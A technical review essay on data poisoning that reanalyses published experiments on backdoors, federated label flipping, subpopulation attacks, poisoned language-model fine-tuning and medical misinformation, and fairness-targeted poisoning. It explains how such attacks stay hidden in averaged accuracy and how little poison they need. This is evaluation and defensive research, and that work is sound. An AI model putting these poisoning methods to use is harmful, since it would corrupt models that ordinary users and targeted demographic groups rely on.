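The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment by Jin and colleagues, who increased the poison step by step and tracked the source class separately. They drew an eighth of CIFAR-10, or 625 clean images per class, and added poison until the source class had as many poisoned images as clean ones. At each step they trained on a random half of the combined data and measured accuracy on the clean images. They repeated this with several samples of clean and poisoned data for each attack.

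In dirty-label attacks with both small patches and larger watermark images, accuracy on the source class fell strongly as the amount of poison increased, while combined accuracy on the other nine classes stayed largely constant. This would be expected if mislabelled aeroplanes moved the boundary into the aeroplane class, and Jin and colleagues interpret it that way, suggesting that the model classifies clean aeroplanes as birds. They did not publish the confusion matrix, which would show how the misclassified aeroplanes were labelled. They also pooled the target class with the eight uninvolved classes, so a change in its accuracy would appear at only a ninth of its size.

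For clean-label attacks, the pattern reversed. As the amount of poison increased, accuracy rose on the class whose images the attacker alters without changing their labels, and fell on the other classes. Jin and colleagues call this altered class the "source class", but in the terms used for other attacks it is the target class, because the trigger is supposed to send images of other classes into it at test time.

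The reversal makes sense given how the attack works. In one version, the attacker blends an aeroplane with a similar-looking bird and keeps the label "aeroplane". Training on such images teaches the model that a bird-like object can be an aeroplane. It then recognises more of the difficult aeroplanes, and probably also mistakes more real birds for aeroplanes. Yu and colleagues' clean-label results weakly support this, because for one of their networks the target class lost less accuracy than the other nine classes did on average. Someone who checks only the target class after a clean-label attack may therefore be checking the class least likely to have lost accuracy.

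These experiments used more poison and less clean data than most attacks. In Jin and colleagues' full-size tests, the attacker poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of one source class. At 20%, overall clean accuracy was on average about 0.4 percentage points lower than that of a model trained only on clean images. The largest gap was 0.7 points, for example from 93.1% to 92.4% when aeroplanes were relabelled as birds. If accuracy on the other classes stayed the same, accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 7 points.

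The attack results from the same tests put a tighter bound on the possible damage. The targeted misclassification rate counts only images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, so for an attack on a single source class it cannot exceed that class's clean accuracy. With a fifth of the ships poisoned, the rate was 93.2%, so the model must still have recognised at least 93.2% of clean ships. The same reasoning gives minimums of 92.9% for horses and 89.3% for cats, so none of these three classes can have collapsed. The attack on aeroplanes was less successful, so the minimum there is only 79.8%, and clean accuracy for that class could have fallen substantially.

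A dirty-label backdoor does not always harm the source class most. In Gu and colleagues' traffic sign results, speed limit signs, the target class, lost much more accuracy than stop signs, the source class. Stop signs with stickers may have made up a large part of the examples labelled "speed limit" and so displaced what the model needed to learn about that class, or the class may just have been fragile.

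### Damage that class accuracy does not count

When clean images from other classes cross into the target region, the target class loses precision, even if its own accuracy does not fall. The table shows two invented cases with ten classes and 1,000 test images per class. Before the attack, the model assigns 1,000 images to the target class, and 950 of them belong to it.

In the dirty-label case, 60 source images that the model used to classify correctly now go to the target class, and nothing else changes. In the clean-label case, the model misclassifies 10 more images from each of the nine other classes as the target class, and correctly classifies 10 more target-class images.

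| | Before | Dirty-label case | Clean-label case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the source class (in the clean-label case, any one of the nine others) | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Accuracy on the target class | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Images assigned to the target class | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,100 |
| Of these, wrongly assigned | 50 | 110 | 140 |
| Precision of the target class | 95.0% | 89.6% | 87.3% |
| Change in clean accuracy | | −0.6 pp | −0.8 pp |

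In the dirty-label case, the number of inputs wrongly classified as the target class more than doubles, while the target class's accuracy stays the same. Clean accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points, close to the drop Jin and colleagues measured when they relabelled aeroplanes as birds, so a loss of this size would not look unusual in a published table.

The clean-label case is harder to notice. No class loses more than 1 percentage point of accuracy and the target class improves, so even a full list of class accuracies would look reassuring. But one in eight predictions of the target class is now wrong, up from one in twenty. Whether this matters depends on the use. If the target class is "benign" in a malware scanner, users rely on precision, the share of "benign" predictions that are correct.

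None of the studies of boundary geometry reports precision for the target class, although a confusion matrix would provide it with no extra work. Measuring it would be the simplest test of the boundary view, which predicts that the extra errors will be inputs wrongly assigned to the target class. Errors spread evenly over all classes would be evidence against that view.

### Triggers that work better on some classes than on others

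If a backdoor depends on where the border lies between particular classes, the trigger should also work better for some classes than for others. Jin and colleagues tested eight pairs of source and target classes in CIFAR-10. The triggers were either patches of at most three by three pixels or watermarks, which were eight-by-eight-pixel pictures such as a peace sign. The table gives the targeted misclassification rate when the attacker poisoned 5% or 20% of the source class.

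| Source → target | Small patch, 5% | Small patch, 20% | Watermark, 5% | Watermark, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane → bird | 17.2% | 79.8% | 75.2% | 87.0% |
| Car → cat | 1.4% | 55.7% | 47.7% | 85.8% |
| Bird → dog | 81.7% | 81.2% | 45.2% | 73.7% |
| Cat → dog | 72.9% | 89.3% | 45.1% | 85.1% |
| Cat → horse | 8.0% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 86.1% |
| Horse → deer | 76.2% | 92.9% | 77.6% | 89.4% |
| Ship → frog | 3.0% | 93.2% | 82.4% | 92.5% |
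| Truck → bird | 75.4% | 41.2% | 69.3% | 78.8% |

With small patches and 5% poison, the rate ranged from 1.4% to 81.7% across class pairs. Cats were classified as dogs far more often than as horses, but the order was reversed with watermarks, so the results don't show that a backdoor is easier to plant between similar classes. The shape, colour and position of each small patch were also random, so the pairs differed in their triggers as well as their classes. It seems clear that the differences between pairs were greatest when the trigger was small and there was little poison. With watermarks and 20% poison, the rate for every pair was between 73.7% and 92.5%.

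The clean-label attacks allow a better comparison because they all used the same trigger, a checkerboard in each corner of the image. In one version, with 20% of the target class poisoned, the rate was 67.4% when the target was horses, 51.3% for aeroplanes, 4.1% for deer and 1.0% for trucks. The exact ranking is not reliable, because each number is the median of only three runs and the rate for deer was higher (14.4%) with half as much poison, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 1% and 67%.

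A small part of the variation is unrelated to the backdoor. Models trained only on clean data misclassified about 2% of birds when the watermark was added in the bird-to-dog tests, but almost no ships or horses in the corresponding tests. Some images are so close to a class boundary that any disturbance can move them across it.

The trigger may also affect classes that the attacker never used as a source. Su and colleagues planted a backdoor with one source class and one target class, and their boundary plots separated backdoored models from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86. If they drew the three images for each plot at random from ten classes, about 73% of the plots contained no image of the source class. The target region therefore probably grew around other classes too, though the plots that did include the source class could account for some of the separation.

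A single attack success rate can hide differences between classes, just as clean accuracy does. If an attack sends nine classes to one target with an overall success rate of 80%, it might work on 80% of the inputs from each class, or on 90% of the inputs from each of eight classes and none from the ninth.

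## The view that serious harm comes from attacks aimed at a class or subpopulation

In most of the backdoor experiments, the damage to clean inputs was small and did not benefit the attacker. Some researchers therefore expect the serious harm to come from attacks that use every poisoned example to make a model fail on one class or one group of ordinary inputs. Experiments on these attacks have measured how much damage they can do and how much of it is visible in overall accuracy.

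### Flipping the labels of one class

The simplest attack of this kind relabels examples of one class as another. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues tested it in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few participants. They train it on their own data and send back the new parameters, which the server averages. Nobody else sees the data, so a participant can relabel all its dog images as cats and otherwise follow the rules.

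Tolpegin and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures that also has ten classes. They divided the training images at random among 50 participants, with five taking part in each of 200 rounds. The table shows how accuracy changed when 10% of the participants were malicious. The last column can be calculated from the others because each class makes up a tenth of the test set.

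| Labels flipped | Source class | Target class | Other eight classes, added together | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane → bird | −6.28 pp | +1.58 pp | +0.34 pp | −0.44 pp |
| Car → truck | −6.22 pp | +2.28 pp | +0.16 pp | −0.38 pp |
| Dog → cat | −6.12 pp | +3.00 pp | +0.17 pp | −0.30 pp |
| Trouser → dress | −2.23 pp | +0.25 pp | +0.01 pp | −0.20 pp |
| Coat → shirt | −9.96 pp | +2.40 pp | +0.09 pp | −0.75 pp |
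| Shirt → T-shirt | −8.87 pp | +2.59 pp | +0.20 pp | −0.61 pp |

The source class lost between 11 and 21 times as much accuracy as the model did overall. Averaging over ten classes accounts for a factor of ten. The rest arises because the target class improved every time, as it did in Jin and colleagues' clean-label attacks, and its gains offset part of the source class's loss.

The dog-to-cat attack did more damage to the source class as the share of malicious participants grew. Accuracy on dogs fell by 25.4 pp when 20% of the participants were malicious, by 49.5 pp at 30%, and from 69.2% to zero at 40%. At 40%, the loss on dogs alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 pp, but overall accuracy fell by only 3.9 pp, from 78.3% to 74.4%. The other nine classes must therefore have gained about 30 pp between them, and judging by the table, most of that gain was probably in accuracy on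 cats.

The damage also depends on who takes part in the last few rounds. When malicious participants were active only in the first 75 rounds, the final model was about as good as an unpoisoned one. When at least one of them took part in the final round, accuracy on dogs was 57.5%, compared with 73.1% when none did. If five of the 50 participants are malicious and the server picks five at random for each round, about 42% of rounds include at least one malicious participant. Testing a single version of the model could therefore miss much of the damage, even if the test measured every class.

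### When overall accuracy does reveal the attack

Papers on federated learning often define these attacks as stealthy. *GShield* (2025), for example, describes targeted label flipping as an attack that makes the model misclassify a source class without significantly degrading its overall performance. That description is fair for the results with 10% malicious participants, but it's harder to apply to an attack that destroys one class out of ten. A 3.9 pp drop might well make the model's owner suspicious.

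The drop can be larger. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports an attack that relabelled circles as donuts during the fine-tuning of an image classifier (further training of an existing model on a smaller data set). The attacked model misclassified 97.8% of the circles in the test set. Circles made up a tenth of that set, which implies a loss of 9.78 pp. Overall accuracy fell by 9.70 pp, from 97.6% to 87.9%. The implied and measured losses differ by four images out of 5,000.

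Gains elsewhere offset almost none of the loss here, but over 40% in the dog-to-cat attack. This is probably because the unpoisoned circle classifier misclassified only 2.4% of its test images, while the federated CIFAR-10 model misclassified more than a fifth.

The attacks in the two experiments also needed different amounts of poisoned data. In *Federated Art Chase*, label flipping had little effect unless it relabelled most of the circles in the training data. The effect depended on that share rather than directly on the fraction of participants who were malicious. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, 40% of the participants held about 40% of the dogs, and relabelling those was enough to bring accuracy on dogs to zero. Dogs and cats look alike in small photographs, which may have made the attack easier, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to be sure. In both cases, the attacker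 had to corrupt a large share of the training data for the class.

Harm to one class can stay hidden in generative models too. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied image generators that produce a picture of whatever class the user requests. Flipped labels make a generator produce pictures of the wrong class. The pictures still look real, so metrics that ignore the labels can miss the error. Shah and Ghosh argue, from theory and from experiments on three image sets, that the damage to meaning grows in proportion to the strength of the poisoning, while the deviation from the true distribution grows with its square. If so, reducing an attack to a tenth of its strength would reduce the damage to a tenth but the deviation to a hundredth.

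### Aiming at a group smaller than a class

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a task with few classes can target a group smaller than a class. Jagielski and colleagues introduced subpopulation attacks, which target a set of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance. The measure can be as simple as whether two people share a race, age band and sex. A subpopulation attack on a single input is an ordinary targeted attack, and one on all possible inputs degrades the whole model.

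The attacker in their experiments is fairly weak. It can add examples to the training data but can't change or remove any, and it can't alter the inputs given to the finished model. It doesn't know the model's parameters or which examples are in the training data. It has a separate sample of data from the same source, enough computing power to train a similar model, and, in most of the tests, knowledge of the network's architecture.

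Jagielski and colleagues define success with two numbers. Let f be the model trained on clean data alone and g the model trained on the same data plus the poison. Let F(x) equal 1 if input x belongs to the chosen group and 0 if it does not. Then

target damage = E[ 1(g(x) ≠ y) − 1(f(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 1 ],

collateral damage = E[ 1(g(x) ≠ y) − 1(f(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 0 ],

where y is the correct label, 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the data distribution. Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. A model that got 10% of a group wrong before the attack and 60% afterwards has suffered target damage of 50 pp.

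Under these definitions, any wrong answer counts, so the attacker doesn't need the model to put the group in a particular class. Jagielski and colleagues also estimate both numbers on test examples that the attacker has not seen and the model was not trained on. An earlier attack on green cars in CIFAR-10 targeted a fixed set of pictures, so its success did not show that the model would fail on other green cars.

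### Two ways to choose the group

With the first method, FeatureMatch, the attacker picks a group by its annotated attributes. Jagielski and colleagues chose the groups from the census data set, UCI Adult, this way. For UTKFace, a set of face photographs from which the model had to predict gender, they combined five race categories with four age bands.

The second method, ClusterMatch, needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on its own sample and records the features the network computes for each example. It then reduces these to ten numbers per example and sorts the examples into 100 clusters of close neighbours with k-means, a standard algorithm. Jagielski and colleagues also tried 50, 200 and 400 clusters and found little difference. The clusters don't always have an obvious description, although one from UTKFace consisted mainly of older white men.

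The attacker chooses a group, takes examples of it from a sample the attacker holds, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data. The poisoning rate α is the number of these examples divided by the size of the group, so α = 1 means one poisoned example for every real one.

The table compares the two methods on the data sets where Jagielski and colleagues tried both. It gives the mean target damage for the five groups with the most damage. For UTKFace, the attacked network had already learned general image features, and only its last layer was trained on the faces.

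| Data set | Method | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | FeatureMatch | 14.3 pp | 21.0 pp | 19.5 pp |
| UCI Adult | ClusterMatch | 19.1 pp | 34.3 pp | 36.7 pp |
| UTKFace | FeatureMatch | 9.4 pp | 14.0 pp | 19.2 pp |
| UTKFace | ClusterMatch | 9.4 pp | 13.2 pp | 33.5 pp |

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that ClusterMatch is nearly always more effective, but on the face data this is true only at the highest poisoning rate. The comparison also favours ClusterMatch simply because it has more groups. Five races and four age bands give at most 20 groups, and the worst five of 100 clusters will tend to look worse than the worst five of 20 groups, even if the typical group is harmed equally.

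### Why the damage can stay inside the group

Suppose that a group of m training examples, all with the correct label c, occupies a region of its own in the network's features, and that the attacker adds αm examples there with the wrong label t. Suppose also that the model can set its answer for this region without changing it anywhere else. If it gives t the probability p and c the probability 1 − p, the training loss from this region is

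−m log(1 − p) − αm log p,

which is smallest at p = α/(1 + α). At α = 0.5, 1 and 2, this gives one third, one half and two thirds. The model answers with whichever label has more examples in the region, so the whole group flips once α exceeds 1. No other region contributes to the expression, and there is no reason for the model's answers elsewhere to change.

The outcome changes if the group shares its region with other examples. If 100 members of the group are mixed with 50 outsiders of the same class, adding 100 poisoned examples leaves 150 correct labels and 100 wrong ones in the region, and the model still answers correctly. With 200 poisoned examples, the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones, and the model misclassifies the 50 outsiders along with the group. A poorly separated group therefore takes more poison to damage, and a successful attack on it harms more outsiders. This is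 why Jagielski and colleagues treat the choice of group as no less important than the choice of poison.

Real networks follow this account only loosely. On CIFAR-10, the worst-hit clusters lost nearly 30 percentage points of accuracy at α = 0.5, where correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones by two to one. Even at α = 2, no group in any experiment fell to zero accuracy. A likely explanation is that the network doesn't treat a cluster as a single unit. Wrong labels can outnumber correct ones in one part of a cluster but not in another.

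### Measured damage in four data sets

Jagielski and colleagues' strongest results come from pretrained networks that they fine-tuned in full. They used VGG-16, an image network, for CIFAR-10 and UTKFace, and BERT, a language model, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For the census data, they trained a small network from scratch. All the groups in the table come from ClusterMatch.

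| Data set | Clean accuracy without poison | Five worst groups, α = 0.5 | Five worst, α = 1 | Five worst, α = 2 | Highest figure for one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 29.4 pp | 61.6 pp | 62.7 pp | 74.2 pp |
| UTKFace | 96.3% | 24.4 pp | 38.5 pp | 43.2 pp | 50.0 pp |
| IMDB | 91.3% | 3.5 pp | 12.9 pp | 30.3 pp | 50.6 pp |
| UCI Adult | 83.7% | 19.1 pp | 34.3 pp | 36.7 pp | 66.7 pp |

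This is far more damage than any backdoor experiment has shown for a class on clean inputs, and it took little poison. On UTKFace at α = 1, the attacker added about 38 photographs to a training set of 7,000. At low poisoning rates, the attack did the least damage on the film reviews, but Jagielski and colleagues attacked only a sample of the review clusters to save time, so they may have missed more vulnerable ones.

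Jagielski and colleagues chose the groups in the table for having the most measured damage. An attacker has to choose a group before seeing the damage. It could rehearse the attack on its own data first, but some of its choices would probably do less damage. Averaged over the ten worst clusters at α = 1, target damage was 51.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 32.9 on UTKFace. Jagielski and colleagues give no figure for a typical cluster.

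The amount of poison in the best-known result is also uncertain. In their introduction, Jagielski and colleagues write that 126 points caused a classification error of 74% in one CIFAR-10 subpopulation. Their table of results gives this case, with target damage of 73.8 pp at α = 1, a size of 144. Size here appears to mean the number of examples in the group, which at α = 1 is also the number of poisoned examples. For UTKFace, this reading fits exactly, since they describe half of the size as the amount of poison at α = 0.5. (It doesn't fit the census data, where they report 48 poisoned points at α = 2 for a group whose listed size is also 48.)

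The two numbers need not conflict, because the listed sizes are averages over the three poisoning rates and a different cluster may have been the worst at each rate. The worst cluster at α = 1 could have had 126 members even though the average was 144. The 126 may also come from the table for a smaller CIFAR-10 network, where the worst group has a listed size of 126.8 but suffered at most 53.5 pp of damage. Either way, the attack used well under 1% of the training data. The 74% is the rise in error, not the error rate, so the model's final error on that cluster was above 74% unless it had made no mistakes there before.

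### Where the fall in overall accuracy comes from

The weighted sum used for classes applies here too. If the group's share of the data is s, then

overall fall = s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage.

The five CIFAR-10 clusters had 181 members on average. If Jagielski and colleagues counted those members among the 25,000 training images, s is 0.72%. The same calculation works for two of the other data sets. All figures are for α = 1.

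| Data set | Group's share of the data | Mean collateral damage | Fall due to the group | Fall due to everything else | Overall fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72% | 1.3 pp | 0.45 pp | 1.29 pp | 1.7 pp |
| UTKFace | 0.54% | 2.9 pp | 0.21 pp | 2.88 pp | 3.1 pp |
| IMDB | 1.09% | 0.53 pp | 0.14 pp | 0.52 pp | 0.7 pp |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from images outside the target group. In a test set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack would cause about 45 new errors among the 72 members of the group and about 129 among the other 9,928 images. An engineer who noticed the drop and checked each new error would find that about three quarters were on images outside the group.

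This split depends on whether Jagielski and colleagues counted the group's members in the training set or the test set, which they do not state. They most plausibly used the training set. With 100 clusters, the average cluster has 250 training images but only 100 test images, and 181 would be large for a test-set cluster when the other most damaged clusters are fairly small. If they counted in the test set, the group would make up 1.8% of it and account for 1.1 pp of the fall, a little less than half.

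These attacks are also easier to notice than the small share of poison suggests. On UTKFace, overall accuracy falls by about 3.1 pp, from 96.3% to roughly 93.2%, so the model makes nearly twice as many mistakes as before. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice. On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy falls by 1.7 pp. Yu and colleagues measured a similar fall of 2 pp for an ordinary backdoor that left its target class almost unharmed, so an owner couldn't distinguish the two cases by overall accuracy.

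Collateral damage is averaged over everything outside the target group, so it isn't clear what it consists of. It could fall on the group's close neighbours, as the argument about separation predicts, or be spread thinly over all the data. Part of it may be chance. In a lighter version of the IMDB test, in which Jagielski and colleagues retrained only the last part of BERT, mean collateral damage was −0.29 pp, so the poisoned models did slightly better outside the target groups than the clean one.

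### The victims are ordinary inputs

With a backdoor, the attacker or an accomplice has to add the trigger to each input, and people who never encounter the trigger are mostly safe. A subpopulation attack needs no further action after training. The model then fails on members of the targeted group who have done nothing unusual, including people with no connection to the training data. Some of the groups Jagielski and colleagues attacked were demographic, such as Black women with a high school education.

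Clean testing cannot reveal a backdoor, because ordinary test data contain no triggers. The errors caused by a subpopulation attack do appear in any test set that includes members of the group, but averaging hides them. In principle, this makes the harm easier to find, but the evaluator has to know which group to check.

How well the attack works depends on what the attacker knows about the model. Jagielski and colleagues formed clusters with features from ResNet-50 and used them to attack VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, mean target damage for the five worst groups was about 16 pp, a quarter of the damage at α = 1 when the attacker used the right architecture. It hardly changed with the amount of poison (α), at 15.9, 15.7 and 16.1 pp for α = 0.5, 1 and 2. If the flipped labels caused all of this damage, quadrupling them should have changed it, so something else may account for part of the 16 points.

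The attacker can also alter the poisoned images, instead of only changing their labels. On UTKFace, when only the last layer of the network was trained, the most elaborate method raised mean target damage over ten groups from 8.4 to 38.6 pp at α = 1, but needed more than five hours of computing per attack. A faster method reached 15.5 pp. When the whole network was trained, the faster method caused less damage than plain label flipping (18.2 pp compared with 23.5 pp), and the elaborate method was too slow to run.

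Another experiment supports the idea that similar examples fail together. Witches' Brew is an existing attack that tries to make a model misclassify a fixed list of images. Jagielski and colleagues used it to target 30 images at a time, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. On average, the model misclassified 7.2% of the targets when they were chosen at random from one class and 13.4% when they came from a single cluster. The highest rates were 30.0% for a random selection and 95.1% for a cluster. The attack method was the same throughout, so the difference comes from the choice of targets.

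### Poisoning a language model on one topic

Developers also judge language models by averages, although these models don't sort inputs into a short list of classes. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose an exam of 1,000 medical questions includes five on a particular vaccine. A model that has learned false claims about that vaccine could get all five wrong, and its score would fall by only 0.5 percentage points.

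The best-known evidence comes from medicine. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from a US government health agency, summarises a *Nature Medicine* article in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training data set. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, models became more harmful when as little as 0.001% of the data was poisoned, and standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an article on how health systems should manage these models, concludes that benchmark performance can't be the main sign of safety.

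The result resembles a subpopulation attack in that a small amount of poison does harm that an average score misses, but it doesn't establish that the harm stayed within the poisoned topics. A benchmark can also miss harm because it tests something else. A multiple-choice exam measures whether a model can pick the right answer from a list, while patients could be harmed by what the model writes when they ask for advice.

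Poisoning sometimes lowers benchmark scores, too. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes experiments that fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on poisoned medical data. The poisoned model scored 61.2 on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, compared with 67.7 for the unpoisoned model. The paper calls the two models' benchmark scores similar, but this drop is larger than the standard errors explain. It is also larger than the drop in any of the subpopulation attacks above, and an evaluator who compared the two scores would almost certainly notice it.

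In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the effect stays on one topic. They fine-tuned 12 openly available language models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmless examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem for a given title. The poisoned responses mentioned an item of the attacker's choosing, such as Guatemala or the year 1997, and the attack used no trigger. It worked if the model mentioned the item whenever it did the poisoned task and left it out everywhere else.

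Sun and colleagues measured two rates, which correspond to target damage and collateral damage. Their attack success rate is the share of outputs on the poisoned task that contain the chosen item (elsewhere the term refers to inputs with a trigger). Their spillover rate is the same share for other tasks, measured on 500 prompts from 50 tasks that were not in the training data. Before fine-tuning, the models never mentioned the items on those tasks.

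For poems, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% over all models and settings, and the most successful attack reached 91.5%. Spillover averaged 0.47%, but it was about 1.3% to 1.4% for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and reached 6.6% in one setting. Scores on three general benchmarks differed from those of the original models by 1.0 percentage points on average and 3.4 at most. "Original" probably means the models before any fine-tuning, in which case the harmless examples may also have caused some of this difference.

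An attacker can tie an unwanted behaviour to one task by poisoning only 1% of the fine-tuning data, with little effect elsewhere, but the behaviour is mild. A poem that mentions Guatemala is not wrong in the way that a misclassified face or false medical advice is. Sun and colleagues chose creative tasks because odd insertions would be conspicuous in tasks such as mathematics. The spillover rate counts only appearances of the planted item, so it would not show whether the model had become generally worse at other tasks.

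Other work suggests that false claims are harder to confine than stray words. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) found that a false medical claim planted in a model also affected its answers on related topics. The researchers edited the model's parameters directly, so their result may not carry over to poisoned training data. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chaudhari and colleagues that did use poisoned training examples, in which faulty patterns of reasoning spread to unrelated tasks. In an image classifier, a group can occupy a region of its own, so the model can misclassify it without affecting other groups. But a fact about a drug bears on many other questions, and a model that has learned a false version may apply it to all of them. That would do more harm, but it would also give a benchmark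 more chances to detect the error.

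## Poisoning that widens gaps between demographic groups

When an attack targets people by race, sex or age, part of the harm is that the model treats one group worse than another. Two models can each be wrong about 14% of people overall, but one may have the same error rate for every group while the other is wrong about 10% of the majority and 30% of a minority. Fairness researchers therefore measure the difference between groups, and some attackers try to widen that difference while keeping overall accuracy the same.

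### Three measures of a gap

Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications. Let ŷ = 1 if the model approves an applicant and y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and let s be the applicant's group, which is 1 or 0.

- The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates, |P(ŷ=1 | s=1) − P(ŷ=1 | s=0)|. It takes no account of who would repay.
- The equalised odds gap compares only people with the same correct answer. It is the larger of two differences, one in the approval rate of those who would repay and one in the approval rate of those who would not: max over y of |P(ŷ=1 | y, s=1) − P(ŷ=1 | y, s=0)|.
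- The group accuracy gap is the difference in the share of correct decisions, |P(ŷ=y | s=1) − P(ŷ=y | s=0)|.

In the invented example below, group A has 800 applicants and group B has 200. Half of each group would repay.

| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved, of the 400 who would repay | 90% | 94% |
| Group A: approved, of the 400 who would not | 10% | 6% |
| Group B: approved, of the 100 who would repay | 90% | 58% |
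| Group B: approved, of the 100 who would not | 10% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 pp | 16 pp |
| Equalised odds gap | 0 pp | 36 pp |
| Group accuracy gap | 0 pp | 20 pp |

Group B loses 32 correct decisions and group A gains 32, so overall accuracy stays at 90%.

The measures can also disagree. If the model approved 80 of the 100 good applicants in group B and none of the bad ones, accuracy in group B would be 90%, the same as in group A before the attack. The accuracy gap would be zero, but good applicants in group B would be 10 pp less likely to get a loan than those in group A. Demographic parity, by contrast, can show a gap even when the model makes no mistakes. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) used COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending. In the paper's version, 65.5% of one gender and 52.6% of the other have the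 label 1, so a perfect model would have a demographic parity gap of 12.9 pp.

### Groups that lose accuracy without any trigger

When Jagielski and colleagues targeted Black women with a high school education in the census data, using two poisoned examples for every real one, accuracy for the group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. That moved the group from about 8 pp above the unpoisoned model's average to about 7 pp below it. An audit that reported only the size of the gap, not its direction, would have shown little change, even though the group's accuracy had dropped by 14.7 pp.

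The demographic parity gap may even have narrowed. The model's initial accuracy on this group was probably high because few of its members earn more than $50,000, so predicting a low income was usually correct. If the poisoned data led the model to predict high incomes for these women, their rate of favourable predictions rose as the model's accuracy on them fell.

Among the faces, the easiest group to attack was Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, for whom accuracy at recognising gender fell from 100% to 60%. For white people aged 30 to 45, it fell by 15.2 percentage points. The first group's figures could come from as few as five test faces, so the true size of the loss is uncertain. The network received only pixels, with no labels for race or age. Jagielski and colleagues point out that it must have learned to distinguish these groups by itself, so leaving sensitive attributes out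 of the data doesn't prevent an attack on a group.

The same kind of attack noticeably lowers overall accuracy if the target group is large and the attacker uses a lot of poison. Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, attacked a model that detects toxic comments, targeting comments on Jewish topics at a poisoning rate of 15%. The accuracy gap between these comments and the others grew from 2.7 to 75.8 pp, and overall accuracy fell from 89.3% to 71.2%. If accuracy on the other comments did not change, these figures imply that the target group made up about a quarter of the test set.

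An attacker may be motivated by commercial competition rather than prejudice. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* describes drug companies that pool private data to train a model of how molecules interact. One company could poison the data so that the model does badly on competitors' drugs.

### Making the answer follow the group

Chan and Tong designed an attack that pushes a model to base its predictions on group membership alone. In the extreme case, the model predicts 1 for everyone in the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The demographic parity and equalised odds gaps are then both 100 percentage points, the highest possible value.

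They prove that enough poison will produce this result in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent of each other within each class. For a person in group s with other features x₁ to x_K, it computes

P(y) × P(s | y) × P(x₁ | y) × … × P(x_K | y)

for both values of y and picks the label with the higher score. Every poisoned example has a label that matches its group, 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other. The attacker also keeps the two labels equally common and chooses the other features so that they reveal less and less about the label. As the poison grows, the ratio between the score of the matching label and the score of the other label becomes a product of three parts. The part for P(y) equals 1, the part for the other features approaches 1, and the part for the group grows without limit.

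The proof assumes an unlimited supply of poison. Suppose instead that the supply is limited, and that 1,000 clean examples are spread evenly over the four combinations of group and label, so group membership doesn't predict the label. If the attacker adds k poisoned examples to each group, all with the label the attack pairs with that group, the odds of that label for a group member become (250 + k) to 250. A hundred poisoned examples in total raise the odds to only 1.2 to 1, which a person's other features can easily outweigh, while a thousand raise them to 3 to 1.

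The practical version of the attack uses less poison than the version in the proof because it concentrates on real people whose predicted label does not yet match their group. For each attack, Chan and Tong generated 100 candidate sets of poison and kept the one with the best balance between disparity and accuracy. They tested the attack on four types of model and three data sets (COMPAS, German credit and a survey of drug use), using gender as the sensitive attribute.

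The table compares the new attack with random anchoring on COMPAS when the attacker added as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones. Random anchoring is an older method that picks a random member of each group, flips its label and adds many copies of it, without changing how common each label is overall. Its results are for the candidate with the highest accuracy.

| Model | New attack: accuracy | New attack: equalised odds gap | Random anchoring: accuracy | Random anchoring: equalised odds gap |
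|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.9 pp | +77.5 pp | −1.5 pp | +13.2 pp |
| Logistic regression | −28.1 pp | +77.0 pp | −0.3 pp | +33.6 pp |
| Decision tree | −30.6 pp | +77.5 pp | −1.3 pp | −5.0 pp |
| Nearest neighbours | −4.4 pp | +15.9 pp | −5.3 pp | +3.4 pp |

Across all three data sets, the new attack widened the equalised odds gap by 67 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. An owner who tested such a model at all would reject it. These results do not fit Chan and Tong's description of the poison as a small fraction of the training data, or of the loss of accuracy as comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse.

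A model with disparity this large can't have good accuracy on these data. Based on the published group sizes, a model that predicted from gender alone would be right about 51% of the time on COMPAS, 59% on the drug survey and 62% on the credit data. Averaging can't hide the harm either, because the disadvantaged group makes up 81% of the COMPAS records, 68% of the credit records and half of the drug survey.

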